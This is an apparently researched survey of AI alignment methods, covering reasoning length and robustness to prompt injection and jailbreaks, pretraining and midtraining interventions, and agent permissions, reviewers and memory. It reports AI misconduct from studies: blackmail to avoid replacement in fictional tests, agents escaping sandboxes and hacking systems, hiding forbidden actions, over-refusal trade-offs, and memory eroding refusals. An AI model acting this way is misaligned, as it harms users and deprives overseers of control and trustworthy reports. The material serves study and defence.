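In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini resisted attacks better when they reasoned for longer. The team did not train the models against the attacks or tell them what to expect. In one group of tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage in which an attacker tried to make it give a wrong answer. Stronger attacks succeeded more often, but at any fixed attack strength, the success rate usually fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened in most tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page.

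Longer reasoning gave little protection against attackers who reworded requests for harmful information. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguous rules, which more reasoning can't resolve. An attacker could remove the harmful purpose from a question, and the answer might then break no policy, even though the automatic grader still counted it as harmful.

Forty people also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They stopped after finding 20 successful prompts at each level. The team then tested each level with the 80 prompts that had worked at the other levels.

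| Level of reasoning | Success rate of prompts found at other levels | Average attempts per successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (highest) | 19% | 22.6 |

Attackers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest. The averages are imprecise because there were only 20 successes per level, so the small differences among the three middle levels mean little. Reused prompts became less effective up to the third level, and their effectiveness hardly changed after that.

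The benefit also holds only on average. At every setting except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical cases. Zaremba and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes gets stuck in unproductive loops. The longest cases may also be the hardest, so the pattern doesn't prove that long reasoning caused the failures. An attacker can also try to make a model reason less, and this attack worked better on o1-mini than on o1-preview.

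Zaremba and colleagues list four requirements for a safe response. Someone must have written adequate rules, and the model must know them, tell instructions apart from other text, and apply the rules to unfamiliar cases. Their experiments show that longer reasoning helps with the last requirement. The others depend on the people who write the rules, on training and on the prompt.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the test on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion weights. They controlled the length of the reasoning with budget forcing. When the model reaches a fixed number of reasoning tokens, the software ends the reasoning and asks for a final answer. If the model stops early, the software adds "Wait" to make it continue.

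As the budget grew from 100 tokens to 16,000, the share of injected instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to 75%. Its success in protecting a secret in its prompt rose from about 60% to 80%. Refusal rates for plainly harmful requests barely changed, and Qwen3-8B's rate stayed near 70% throughout.

These gains came partly from the prompts, which told the models not to follow instructions in the material they were reading. Wu, Xiang and colleagues say this was the main source of the improvement on injected instructions. More reasoning helped the models recognise and obey this rule. The results for QwQ-32B therefore show the combined effect of extra instructions and longer reasoning on a model trained to reason.

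### When others can read the reasoning

Longer reasoning can make a system less secure if attackers can read the chain of thought. If each token has at least a probability p of revealing something harmful, the chance that a chain of L tokens reveals it is at least

1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

If p is one in 10,000, this is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. Wu, Xiang and colleagues checked the reasoning for such material, regardless of the final answer. For a 14-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek R1, the share of reasoning chains without injected content fell from about 90% at the smallest budget to below 20% at the largest.

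The harm depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who wants to control the answer gains nothing if the model considers an injected instruction in its reasoning but ignores it in its answer. But if the attacker wants a password, it is enough for the password to appear in reasoning they can read. Hiding the reasoning doesn't remove the risk entirely, because some models call outside tools while they reason, and attackers can sometimes get a model to reveal its reasoning.

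### How much the reasoning decides

The flat results on harmful requests may have another cause besides ambiguous rules. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied when four open reasoning models settle on refusing or complying with a request. They trained a simple classifier on the model's activations at the first token of its reasoning. Depending on the model, the classifier predicted whether it would refuse or comply with 76% to 88% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

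Being able to predict a decision early doesn't show that the reasoning has no effect. Ri and colleagues therefore cut chains of thought off at various points and sampled eight final answers from each fragment. If a share q of the answers are refusals, they measure disagreement as

4q(1 − q)

which is 1 when half the answers are refusals and 0 when all the answers agree. After only 20% of the reasoning, the average was below 0.2 for every model. For comparison, a prompt on which 95% of answers agree has a value of 0.19. The rest of the reasoning rarely changed the outcome.

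They also compared each model with and without reasoning. The majority decision was the same either way for between 70% and 97% of prompts, and reasoning did not improve any model on both harmful and harmless requests. It made three models more likely to comply with both kinds of request, and GPT-OSS-20B more likely to refuse both.

Ri and colleagues acknowledge that an early decision isn't always a fault, because many requests are easy to judge. Their tests covered only refusals, in models much smaller than the leading ones. The results still fit those of Wu, Xiang and colleagues, who found that longer reasoning helped models apply an explicit rule in the prompt but did much less to improve their judgement of which requests to refuse.

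Ri and colleagues then tested nine safety methods. Three insert safety reminders into the model's reasoning as it answers, and the other six train the model. None reduced both harmful compliance and unnecessary refusals on any of the four models. Without any of the methods, Qwen3-8B complied with 86.9% of a deliberately difficult set of harmful requests and refused 6.0% of harmless ones. A safety reminder at the start of its reasoning lowered harmful compliance to 68.2% but raised unnecessary refusals to 13.5%. Fine-tuning it on safety reasoning that it had generated itself lowered harmful compliance further, to 30.9%, but raised unnecessary refusals to 44.6%.

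*RAPO* (2026), which presents one of the six training methods, reports that successful refusals contain a higher share of safety-related reasoning than successful attacks. It concludes that models should reason more about safety when a prompt is complex. The findings of Ri and colleagues suggest another explanation, that a model already on course to refuse naturally writes more about safety.

### Unsafe behaviour kept from the base model

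Pathmanathan and Huang found that deliberative alignment can leave some of a model's earlier unsafe behaviour in place. They used seven reasoning models as teachers and six smaller models, with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, as students. Each teacher read the relevant safety policy and wrote reasoning and answers for prompts from a set of about 41,000. The team filtered these responses, removed the policy and fine-tuned each student on what remained. In OpenAI's procedure, the model learns from its own reasoning instead.

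When the team sampled eight answers to each harmful request, many of the students' failures were inconsistent. A student might give an unsafe answer at first but safe ones in most of the other samples. If each answer to a request has a 30% chance of being unsafe, all eight will be unsafe less than once in 10,000 requests, so choosing well among them could remove nearly all such failures.

The team's method relies on a difference between the student before and after the safety training, which they call the base and tuned models. The software runs each answer through both and compares the activations at the last token:

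similarity = (h_tuned · h_base) / ( |h_tuned| × |h_base| )

The similarity is 1 if the two lists of activations point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, if the base model's activations are (2, 1), the similarity is about 0.99 when the tuned model's are (3, 1) and about 0.71 when they are (1, 3). Unsafe answers tended to have a higher similarity, as if the training had changed the model less in those cases. The software therefore returns the answer with the lowest similarity. This is a form of best-of-n, with the base model in place of a reward model.

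Across all teacher-student pairs, this method reduced the success rate of attacks by 28.2%, 31.3% and 35.4% on three tests, compared with taking a single answer. After a further stage of reinforcement learning, the reductions were 21.9%, 35.3% and 48.0%. Choosing an answer at random made little difference, and choosing the one the model was most confident in made safety much worse. The method had almost no effect on models with ordinary instruction tuning, which suggests that the inconsistency came from how the students learned to reason.

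Before reinforcement learning, scores fell by 7.6% on school mathematics and 11.4% on general knowledge, though Pathmanathan and Huang describe the loss of other abilities as minimal. The method also did little against an attacker who kept revising the prompt. For one student, deliberative alignment had cut the success rate of such attacks from 68% to 18%, and sampling left it at 18%. For another, sampling lowered it only from 68% to 66%. The same safety classifier filtered the training data and judged the results, so some of the improvement may reflect that classifier's criteria for safety.

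This method uses more samples, but it works on models trained in a particular way. It also needs access to the activations of both the tuned and base models.

### Larger and newer models

In 2026 tests on larger models, longer reasoning had mixed effects on safety. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, tested 15 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on inputs that either stated a harmful aim outright or required the model to infer it from a long text. With the longest inputs, the models responded safely 95% of the time on average when the aim was explicit, but only 40% to 45% when they had to infer it. They could infer harmless aims in the same way, so a failure to find the information doesn't fully explain the gap. More reasoning made refusals more likely but used more compute and didn't eliminate unsafe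 responses. For another kind of attack, *Safety Paradox* (2026) reports that more reasoning protected OpenAI's models, but protected several others inconsistently or even made them less safe.

Results on more recent models also show gains from training and from extra instructions. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks in its tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and credits new training techniques. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better in the company's own app, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through an interface with no system prompt. It reports a similar benefit from those instructions for Claude Mythos 5.1. Safety instructions can therefore still improve a model that has had extensive safety training.

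Resistance to prompt injection has improved greatly since the experiments on o1 and QwQ-32B. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The 2025 experiments are still useful for comparing short and long reasoning in the same model, but their attack success rates are much too high to describe a model like Opus 5.

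## Alignment during pretraining and midtraining

Almost all the training-time methods described so far, from RLHF to deliberative alignment, belong to post-training. Surveys often use "training" in the same narrow sense, and the one by Wang, Duan and colleagues has no class for pretraining. But before post-training begins, a large model has learned from trillions of tokens, which include insults, falsehoods and stories about AIs that turn against people. Developers can change this material too. CTRL, the 2019 model, learned its control codes in pretraining, but alignment research then concentrated on adjusting finished base models.

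Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) argued in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* that developers should bring in human preferences from the start of training instead of waiting until fine-tuning. Ordinary pretraining teaches a model to imitate undesirable text, which fine-tuning then has to make it unlearn, and large models are slow to forget their training data.

### Tagging good and bad text

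"Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences" (Korbak et al., 2023) describes small models, with 124 million weights, pretrained on 3.3 billion tokens. The aim was to keep them from generating toxic text, personal information such as e-mail addresses, and Python code that breaks the language's style guide. An automatic scorer rated every sentence or line of the training data. The most successful method, conditional training, put a tag before each sentence or line, "good" if its score passed a threshold and "bad" if not. The model learned to predict the tags along with the text, and was later given a "good" tag to start from when generating text.

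This is closely related to the Bayes' rule correction in FUDGE, which raised the probability of "may" after "This treatment" from 0.4 to 0.86 in the earlier example. Suppose "will" and "may" follow those words in the training data in the same proportions as before, and the scorer approves the sentences with each word as often as FUDGE's classifier predicted they would be cautious. The model should then learn to give "may" a probability of 0.86 after a "good" tag, with no correction during generation. Deleting the disapproved sentences would also produce 0.86, but the model would learn nothing from the deleted text.

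With tags, the average toxicity score of the models' output fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Filtering, which removed low-scoring documents, ranked first or second at preventing unwanted text, but on two of the three tasks it reduced general ability the most. Korbak and colleagues estimated general ability from the KL divergence between each model and GPT-3.

They then compared models that saw tags throughout pretraining with models that saw them only in the second half or the last tenth. The score on personal information was 0.0013 with tags throughout, 0.0018 with tags in the second half and 0.0023 with tags in the last tenth. The model with tags throughout also resisted attacks better. An automated attacker needed ten rounds of improving its prompts to do as much damage to that model as it did in one round to a model that had seen tags only late. But the attacker's success kept growing over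 the ten rounds, so none of the models was safe against repeated attempts.

This is good evidence that more tagged text helps, but weaker evidence that text seen early in training has more effect, because the models that started late also saw fewer tags. The comparison also leaves out RLHF. Korbak and colleagues tried reinforcement learning but dropped it when it did worse than supervised fine-tuning. Like Chain of Hindsight, the method needs the software to supply a tag at inference.

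### Four ways to change the data

Developers have since tried several changes to pretraining data. The table shows what each would do with a web page that recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine.

| Change | What happens to the page | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | The developer removes it | The model may not learn to recognise the danger |
| Rewriting | Another model keeps the facts and explains the danger | The result depends on the rewriting model |
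| Tagging | It stays, with a tag that marks it as harmful | The software has to use the tag at inference |
| Adding documents | It stays, and the developer adds text about an AI that warns against such doses | The model may learn to describe good behaviour without adopting it |

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) is a leading example of filtering. Tice, Radmard and colleagues note in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) that filtering can leave a model ignorant of chosen technical topics. This helps when the knowledge itself is dangerous, but it doesn't teach the model how to behave. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a related, more flexible method called modular pretraining, which confines dual-use knowledge to separate modules that an operator can switch on or off.

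*Safety Pretraining* (Maini and colleagues, 2025) combines rewriting with tagging. It also turns the most harmful pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request, briefly explains why and sometimes offers a safe alternative. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports that this made models much more robust after fine-tuning on harmless data.

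### Documents about AIs

Tice and colleagues suspected that a model learns from its pretraining data how AIs are expected to behave, so stories about treacherous AIs could make it treacherous, an effect known as self-fulfilling misalignment. To test this, they trained four models with 6.9 billion weights each, on 500 billion tokens of pretraining data and 50 billion of midtraining data. One model learned from ordinary web text. Another learned from web text with most discussion of AI removed, using a list of blocked terms that flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. The last two learned from ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic documents, such as news articles, lectures and science fiction, which showed AIs acting badly for one model and well for the other.

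The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering one aligned and one misaligned action. In one, the model is designing its successor. It can make the successor follow its developers' goals, or secretly make it loyal to the model's own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The team held out the other 1,503 to see whether any effect would carry over. Before post-training, the base models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

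| Data | Questions with related documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples therefore helped far more than removing bad ones. One likely reason is that many of the added documents show an AI considering the harmful option and explain why it rejected it. The filtered model's training data contained hardly any examples of an AI facing such a choice.

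All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. With a system prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the model given good examples in earlier training chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Since both had the same post-training and prompt, the 25-point gap comes from the earlier data. A commercial developer might see a smaller gap, because the safety data in this post-training dealt mainly with misuse and toxic language, while the test was about deception and power-seeking.

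One result does not fit the hypothesis well. After post-training, the model that had read about misaligned AIs chose the misaligned action less often than the ordinary model, with or without the system prompt. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. When they added documents about misaligned AIs only late in base training, the harm could last through post-training. In follow-up experiments that included reinforcement learning, these documents helped as much as documents about aligned AIs in most settings. Both kinds may work mainly by making ideas about alignment more prominent in the base model, regardless of how the AIs in them behave.

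The questions are also a narrow test, because each one states the dilemma and lists both options, so the model only has to pick one. An agent in the middle of a long task would have to notice the dilemma itself, but Tice and colleagues' models were too weak to be tested on such tasks. Each base model took about 20,000 processor-hours to train, so the team couldn't repeat the runs to measure how much the results vary by chance.

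Adding the documents late was nearly as effective as adding them throughout. After post-training, the rate was 13.2% for the model trained on good examples throughout base training, and 15.2% for the model trained on them only in a short extra stage at the end, which used about a tenth as much synthetic text. Adding them late also lowered general ability slightly less. The average score on seven benchmarks was 49% for the ordinary model, 47% for the model given the documents late, and 45% for the model given them throughout.

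### Starting early or late

To test timing more directly, Sam and colleagues used the methods of *Safety Pretraining* to train four models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. The rewritten pages, refusals and tags were added from the start for one model, after 20% of training for another, and after 60% for a third. Until then, the models saw only safe text. The fourth model saw only safe text throughout.

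The best starting point depended on how the models generated text. With ordinary sampling, the base models that started after 20% or 60% were the safest, and the one that saw only safe text was the least safe. The same starting points did best after instruction tuning. After further fine-tuning on school mathematics, which can weaken safety training, the model that started after about 20% was the safest.

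With a decoding method called SafeBeam, it was usually best to start at the beginning. SafeBeam uses the tags from pretraining. The developer inserts a tag at random places in harmful documents, with a 5% chance at each token. If the model learns this pattern exactly, then

P(tag next | text so far) = 0.05 × P(harmful document | text so far)

so the tag's probability shows how harmful the model takes the text to be. SafeBeam builds on beam search, which extends several partial answers at once and keeps the most probable. It follows ten partial answers and repeatedly discards the half with the highest probability of a tag. If the tag had a probability of 0.04 after "This treatment will cure" and 0.005 after "This treatment may help", the model would be giving the two texts an 80% and a 10% chance of being harmful. The software would drop "will cure" first.

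FUDGE needs a separate classifier for this purpose, but SafeBeam uses the language model itself. By the weight criterion, the tagging is a training-time method and the search is an inference-time method, but the search wouldn't work if the model hadn't been trained on the tags. A copy of the weights would include what the model learned about the tags, but its user would also need the search software to run SafeBeam.

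SafeBeam benefits from an early start, probably because the model has longer to connect the tag with harmful text. A simple classifier trained on the activations also separated safe from harmful text best in the models that had seen tags from the beginning. But when an attacker optimised a string of characters to break each model, SafeBeam worked best on the models that first saw tags 20% or 60% of the way through training.

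Sam and colleagues did not vary timing alone, because models that started earlier also saw more rewritten and tagged text. But quantity can't be all that mattered, since starting at 0% was not always the safest. Their results show that developers can't choose the best time to introduce safety data without knowing how the model will generate answers.

### Principles before examples

Intervening during midtraining is cheaper than during pretraining because developers can start from an existing base model. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) used midtraining to control what a model learns from later fine-tuning. They trained a base model on synthetic documents that discuss a model spec, a developer's written description of how a model should behave, and then fine-tuned it on example conversations.

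In their simplest experiment, the examples expressed preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences could come from valuing affordable things or from favouring American ones. The team gave two copies of Llama 3.1 8B different specs, one explaining the preferences by affordability and the other by a liking for America, then fine-tuned both on the same conversations. The first model then preferred affordable art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

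Bayes' rule offers a rough picture of why this works, though training does not literally apply it. For two values A and B and a set of examples D,

P(A | D) / P(B | D) = P(A) / P(B) × P(D | A) / P(D | B)

If the examples fit both values equally well, the last ratio is 1, and what the model learned earlier determines which value it ends up with.

Li and colleagues also tried the method on agentic misalignment, in which an AI agent does something unethical to protect itself or its goals. In their test, the model handles a company's e-mail, learns that it may be replaced and has a chance to prevent this, for example by leaking company data. Part of the spec explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement. None of the example conversations involved tools or long tasks.

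| Model | No added alignment training | Fine-tuning with reasoning, as in deliberative alignment | Midtraining and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Midtraining also cut the number of example conversations the models needed by a factor of 10 to 60, depending on the model and the type of example. But Qwen3-32B came close to zero without midtraining when it was fine-tuned on up to 80,000 examples that included reasoning. Enough fine-tuning can therefore close the gap, at least on a test that models can pass almost completely.

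Explaining the rules also helped. A model trained on a spec that only listed rules sometimes reinterpreted them to justify harmful actions. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of this misuse was 20% with the rules alone, 12% with more detailed rules, and 2% with the original rules and the reasons for them.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic used similar documents to train its Claude models. Claude 4 had sometimes blackmailed people in fictional tests, and the team traced this largely to gaps in its safety training, which consisted mostly of chat. They believe the model fell back on expectations about AI from its pretraining when it faced unfamiliar situations. One sign of this was that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse in one test when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

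They therefore trained a base model on two kinds of synthetic text before fine-tuning it on ordinary chat. Some documents discussed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. Others were stories about AIs that behaved admirably, often with descriptions of the character's reasons and inner state. None of the stories targeted blackmail, yet the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning. But the team used only tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour, so the result doesn't show whether the improvement would last under rewards that favour harmful behaviour.

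Kutasov and colleagues got an even larger improvement from post-training data. They first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations much like those in the test. The average rate of misaligned actions over three scenarios fell only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also reasoned about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%. In the most efficient dataset, which looked quite different from the test, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives careful advice. Training on just 3 million tokens of this data brought the rate close to zero, and the model also did better on a broader audit than models trained on imitations of the test.

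The two experiments show that a small set of post-training data can generalise well if it teaches reasons. They had different starting points and measures, so we can't conclude from the 19% and the near-zero rate that advice works better than documents.

### Where the effect disappears

Other experiments have found limits to what midtraining can do. One team midtrained Nemotron 3 Super, a base model with 120 billion weights, on documents about Anthropic's constitution. Right after midtraining, its blackmail rate was 18.5 percentage points lower than a control model's. The difference was 18.7 points after supervised fine-tuning and 17.5 after further fine-tuning on school mathematics.

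The same training gave an advantage when a user pressured the model over two turns, when values conflicted, and in a test of whether the model behaved differently when it thought nobody was monitoring it. All three advantages appeared after midtraining but disappeared after supervised fine-tuning. The documents may have changed the model's default behavior more than its ability to hold to a principle when something in the conversation conflicts with it. The team did not fine-tune another model on the same content, so the experiment can't show that midtraining was the best stage for it.

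Conflicting examples can also undo the effect. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a task in which a model chooses ships for trading runs. They midtrained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of ethical rules, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. But when the team replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

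Bayes' rule suggests why a few conflicting examples can matter so much. Suppose midtraining makes the charter a thousand times more likely than profit as an explanation of the examples. Ambiguous examples don't change those odds, however many there are. If each conflicting example is ten times more likely under profit, three of them make the two explanations equally likely, and a fourth makes profit ten times more likely. Real training is much less tidy, but a developer with thousands of examples can easily include a few that favor profit.

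In conversation, both versions of the model described the charter correctly and expressed about the same support for it. A developer who only asked the model about its values would have missed the change.

Baines and colleagues also left two of the charter's seven rules out of the fine-tuning examples. The midtrained GLM model followed those two rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a control. The gain was smaller still when the midtraining documents described the rules without showing anyone follow them. The task is artificial, and the team's post-training was much shorter than a company's. Even so, the result gives developers reason to doubt that documents will cover whatever their examples leave out.

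Some evidence suggests that harmless later training can also remove an advantage gained in midtraining. In *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained Llama 3.1 8B on documents that associate AI with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on a test of such compassion, while a version trained on questions and answers scored 40%. The comparison was uneven, because the first model had trained on about 5.1 million relevant tokens and the second on about 0.2 million. The first model's advantage was gone after fine-tuning on 5,000 unrelated examples.

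Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives a less hopeful view from inside Anthropic than Kutasov and colleagues did seven months earlier. Lindsey thinks that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Kutasov and colleagues had also found poor generalisation. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on imitations of the blackmail test, hardly ever blackmailed but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Their success with documents and advice shows that good generalisation is possible, but Lindsey's assessment suggests that developers still can't count on it.

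### Stage of training against training and inference

The evidence doesn't support a simple rule that earlier is better. In Tice and colleagues' experiments, using documents only in a short stage at the end of base training achieved most of the effect of using them throughout. Reinforcement learning, the last stage, can also have broad effects. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, used it to train beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The models improved on dozens of benchmarks, including some outside the areas covered in training, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure.

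None of these studies shows whether the stage matters more than the division between training and inference. That would require delivering the same content in pretraining, midtraining, post-training and the prompt, then running the same tests, but the studies usually change the amount or form of the text along with the stage. Content seems to matter at least as much as timing, since in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, stories, reasons and advice worked much better than plain examples of the right action.

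Classing a method as training-time or inference-time indicates whether a copy of the weights will keep its effect, but leaves out the stage of training. The order of the stages helps explain what a model will learn from an ambiguous example, as the two models with the same cheese preferences show. A developer who treats training as a single class could carefully compare two fine-tuning datasets and overlook the midtraining that determines how the model generalises from either one.

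## Agents: permissions, memory and the software around the model

Knowing every stage of a model's training isn't enough to tell what the model will do as part of an agent. In an agent, a language model works on a task by choosing actions, such as opening a file or sending a message. Software carries out each action and returns the result, and the model then chooses the next action.

The division between training and inference assumes one model and one answer. An agent may take hundreds of actions on a single task. If each of 500 actions had an independent 0.1% chance of causing harm, the chance that at least one did so would be about 39%. An action also has no effect until the software carries it out, so for a single step

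P(harm) = P(model proposes a harmful action) × P(software carries it out, given that the model proposes it)

RLHF and guided decoding make the model less likely to propose a harmful action, while a permission rule can prevent the harm without changing what the model proposes.

### The parts of a scaffold

Developers call the software around the model a scaffold or a harness. According to *What makes a harness a harness* (2026), its essential parts include a loop and an interface to tools. Without the loop, the system answers once and stops, and without tools it can't affect anything outside its own text. An office agent, for example, would need tools to read a company's e-mail and pay its invoices.

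| Part | In the office agent | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | "Don't pay an invoice if the supplier's bank details have changed" | the model following the text |
| Tools | functions that fetch e-mail and send payments | ordinary code |
| Permissions | a rule that allows payments, blocks them or requires approval | ordinary code |
| Sandbox | an isolated environment for any program the agent runs, with access to one folder and no internet | the operating system |
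| Approval step | a person confirms each payment | that person's attention |
| Filters | checks for hidden instructions in incoming e-mail and private data in outgoing e-mail | fixed rules or a trained classifier |
| Memory | notes on suppliers and earlier payments | which notes the software retrieves and how the model uses them |
| Other models | a second model that reviews each payment | the second model's judgement |

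The instruction makes a bad payment less likely, while a permission rule can block the payment whatever the model writes. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) draws the same distinction for instructions that an agent loads from a file. The model reads those instructions as context, so a mandatory check has to run outside the model.

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a user can type "don't push" to tell the agent not to send its changes to a shared repository, and the software that reviews the agent's actions will block a push. But the reviewing software finds this instruction by rereading the conversation, so the instruction can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic's *permission modes* guide recommends a deny rule to anyone who needs a hard guarantee.

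### One model with three kinds of access

Agents with access to e-mail are already in ordinary use. ChatGPT's agent can connect to e-mail and document stores, and OpenAI says the agent pauses for clarification or confirmation when needed.

Suppose fraudsters send the company 500 invoices a year in the names of real suppliers, with new bank details, and the office agent's model proposes to pay 2% of them. The company considers three kinds of access. It keeps the prompt identical in all three cases by always describing the payment tool, and the software decides what happens when the model tries to use it.

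| Access | Fraudulent invoices paid per year | Worst direct result |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | 0 | a summary that misleads an employee or reveals private information |
| Payment with approval, if the approver spots 90% of the frauds | 1 | a loss that the approver misses |
| Payment with approval, if the approver spots 13.6% | about 9 | the same, but far more often |
| Unrestricted payment | 10 | a loss of everything in the account |

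The model proposes ten fraudulent payments in every row. Its weights, prompt and decoding method stay the same, so neither training-time nor inference-time alignment, as defined so far, accounts for the differences between rows. A rule that blocked all payments above $1,000 would also limit the loss from each fraud without making the model better at recognising one.

### Permissions in current products

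OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two controls on Codex, the company's coding agent. The sandbox mode sets what the agent can technically do, and the approval policy sets when it must ask first. The settings range from read-only to full access with no sandbox and no approvals. By default, on a user's own computer, the agent can't use the network and can write only in its current workspace. It has to ask before it goes beyond those limits.

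A sandbox can fail to contain an agent if it is badly built. Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, which draws on a Bloomberg report, Stanciuc (2026) names Hugging Face as one of four companies affected.

Claude Code has several permission modes. In manual mode, it asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, now the usual starting mode, it checks each action in a fixed order, generally starting with the user's own rules. Most read-only actions and edits inside the working folder then go ahead, and a second model reviews nearly everything else. A deny rule applies in every mode, even the one that skips almost all other checks.

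Anthropic moved away from manual approval because people rarely refuse requests. According to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests. In a coding study with 1,053 hired professional testers, the company replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while the reviewing model blocked 89%. The testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

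The testers might have been more careful with their own code or their employer's money, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. Still, the gap is very large, and the decline over a session suggests that an approval step protects less the more often it interrupts. Users are more careful with larger decisions, since they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes. The office agent's approver would probably do better checking a few large payments than hundreds of small ones.

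OpenAI's similar reviewer for Codex checks only actions that would leave the sandbox. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate its use inside the company with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. After the seven refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. On artificial test cases, the reviewer caught 90.3% of actions in which an agent overstepped its task and 99.3% of those caused by three kinds of prompt injection.

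### Filters trained earlier and used now

Many filters in a scaffold are trained models. *Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models* describes guardrails that range from lists of forbidden words to small classifiers and full language models such as Llama Guard. A developer trains such a model in advance and applies it while another model runs, so it counts as an inference-time method for the same reason as Aligner, the trained corrector.

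The reviewers in Claude Code and Codex are general language models that apply a written policy. Claude Code's reviewer is Claude Sonnet 5 by default, and Codex's was GPT-5.4 Thinking in April 2026. A developer can improve such a reviewer without training it. The safety company Apollo Research tested Claude Code's reviewer with artificial attacks, and the reviewer missed 12% of them. After Anthropic gave the reviewer more information, such as whether a repository was public, it missed 7%.

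Giving a reviewer more information isn't always safer. Claude Code sends its reviewing model the user's messages and most of the agent's actions, but not the results of those actions, so text hidden in a web page can't manipulate the reviewer directly. In the office agent, the same design would keep a fraudster's e-mail from the reviewer, but the reviewer might then be unable to tell that the bank details in the e-mail were new.

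### Memory

Memory is the hardest part of an agent to place on either side of the division. After a task, the software or the model writes a note. When a new task x arrives, the software retrieves the relevant notes M(x) and adds them to the prompt, so the probability of an action a becomes

P(a | instructions, x, M(x))

A note saved in an agent's memory in March can change a payment the agent makes in June, even though the model's weights stay the same. The note lasts from one session to the next, as the effects of training do, but anyone with access to the file can edit or delete it like a prompt. Unlike an ordinary system prompt, the note is often written by the agent itself, and perhaps no person reads it.

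Notes can become less accurate as they accumulate. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term "semantic drift" for one form of this and attributes it mainly to repeated summarising. For example, "the director approved one urgent payment to this supplier" might become "payments to this supplier are approved".

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured how memory affected a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked through three rounds of ordinary programming problems and summarised the strategies that had helped. Its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% before this process to 54.4% with its own summaries in the prompt. Adding a line that told the model to treat the memories as reference material and decide independently raised the rate to 66.9%.

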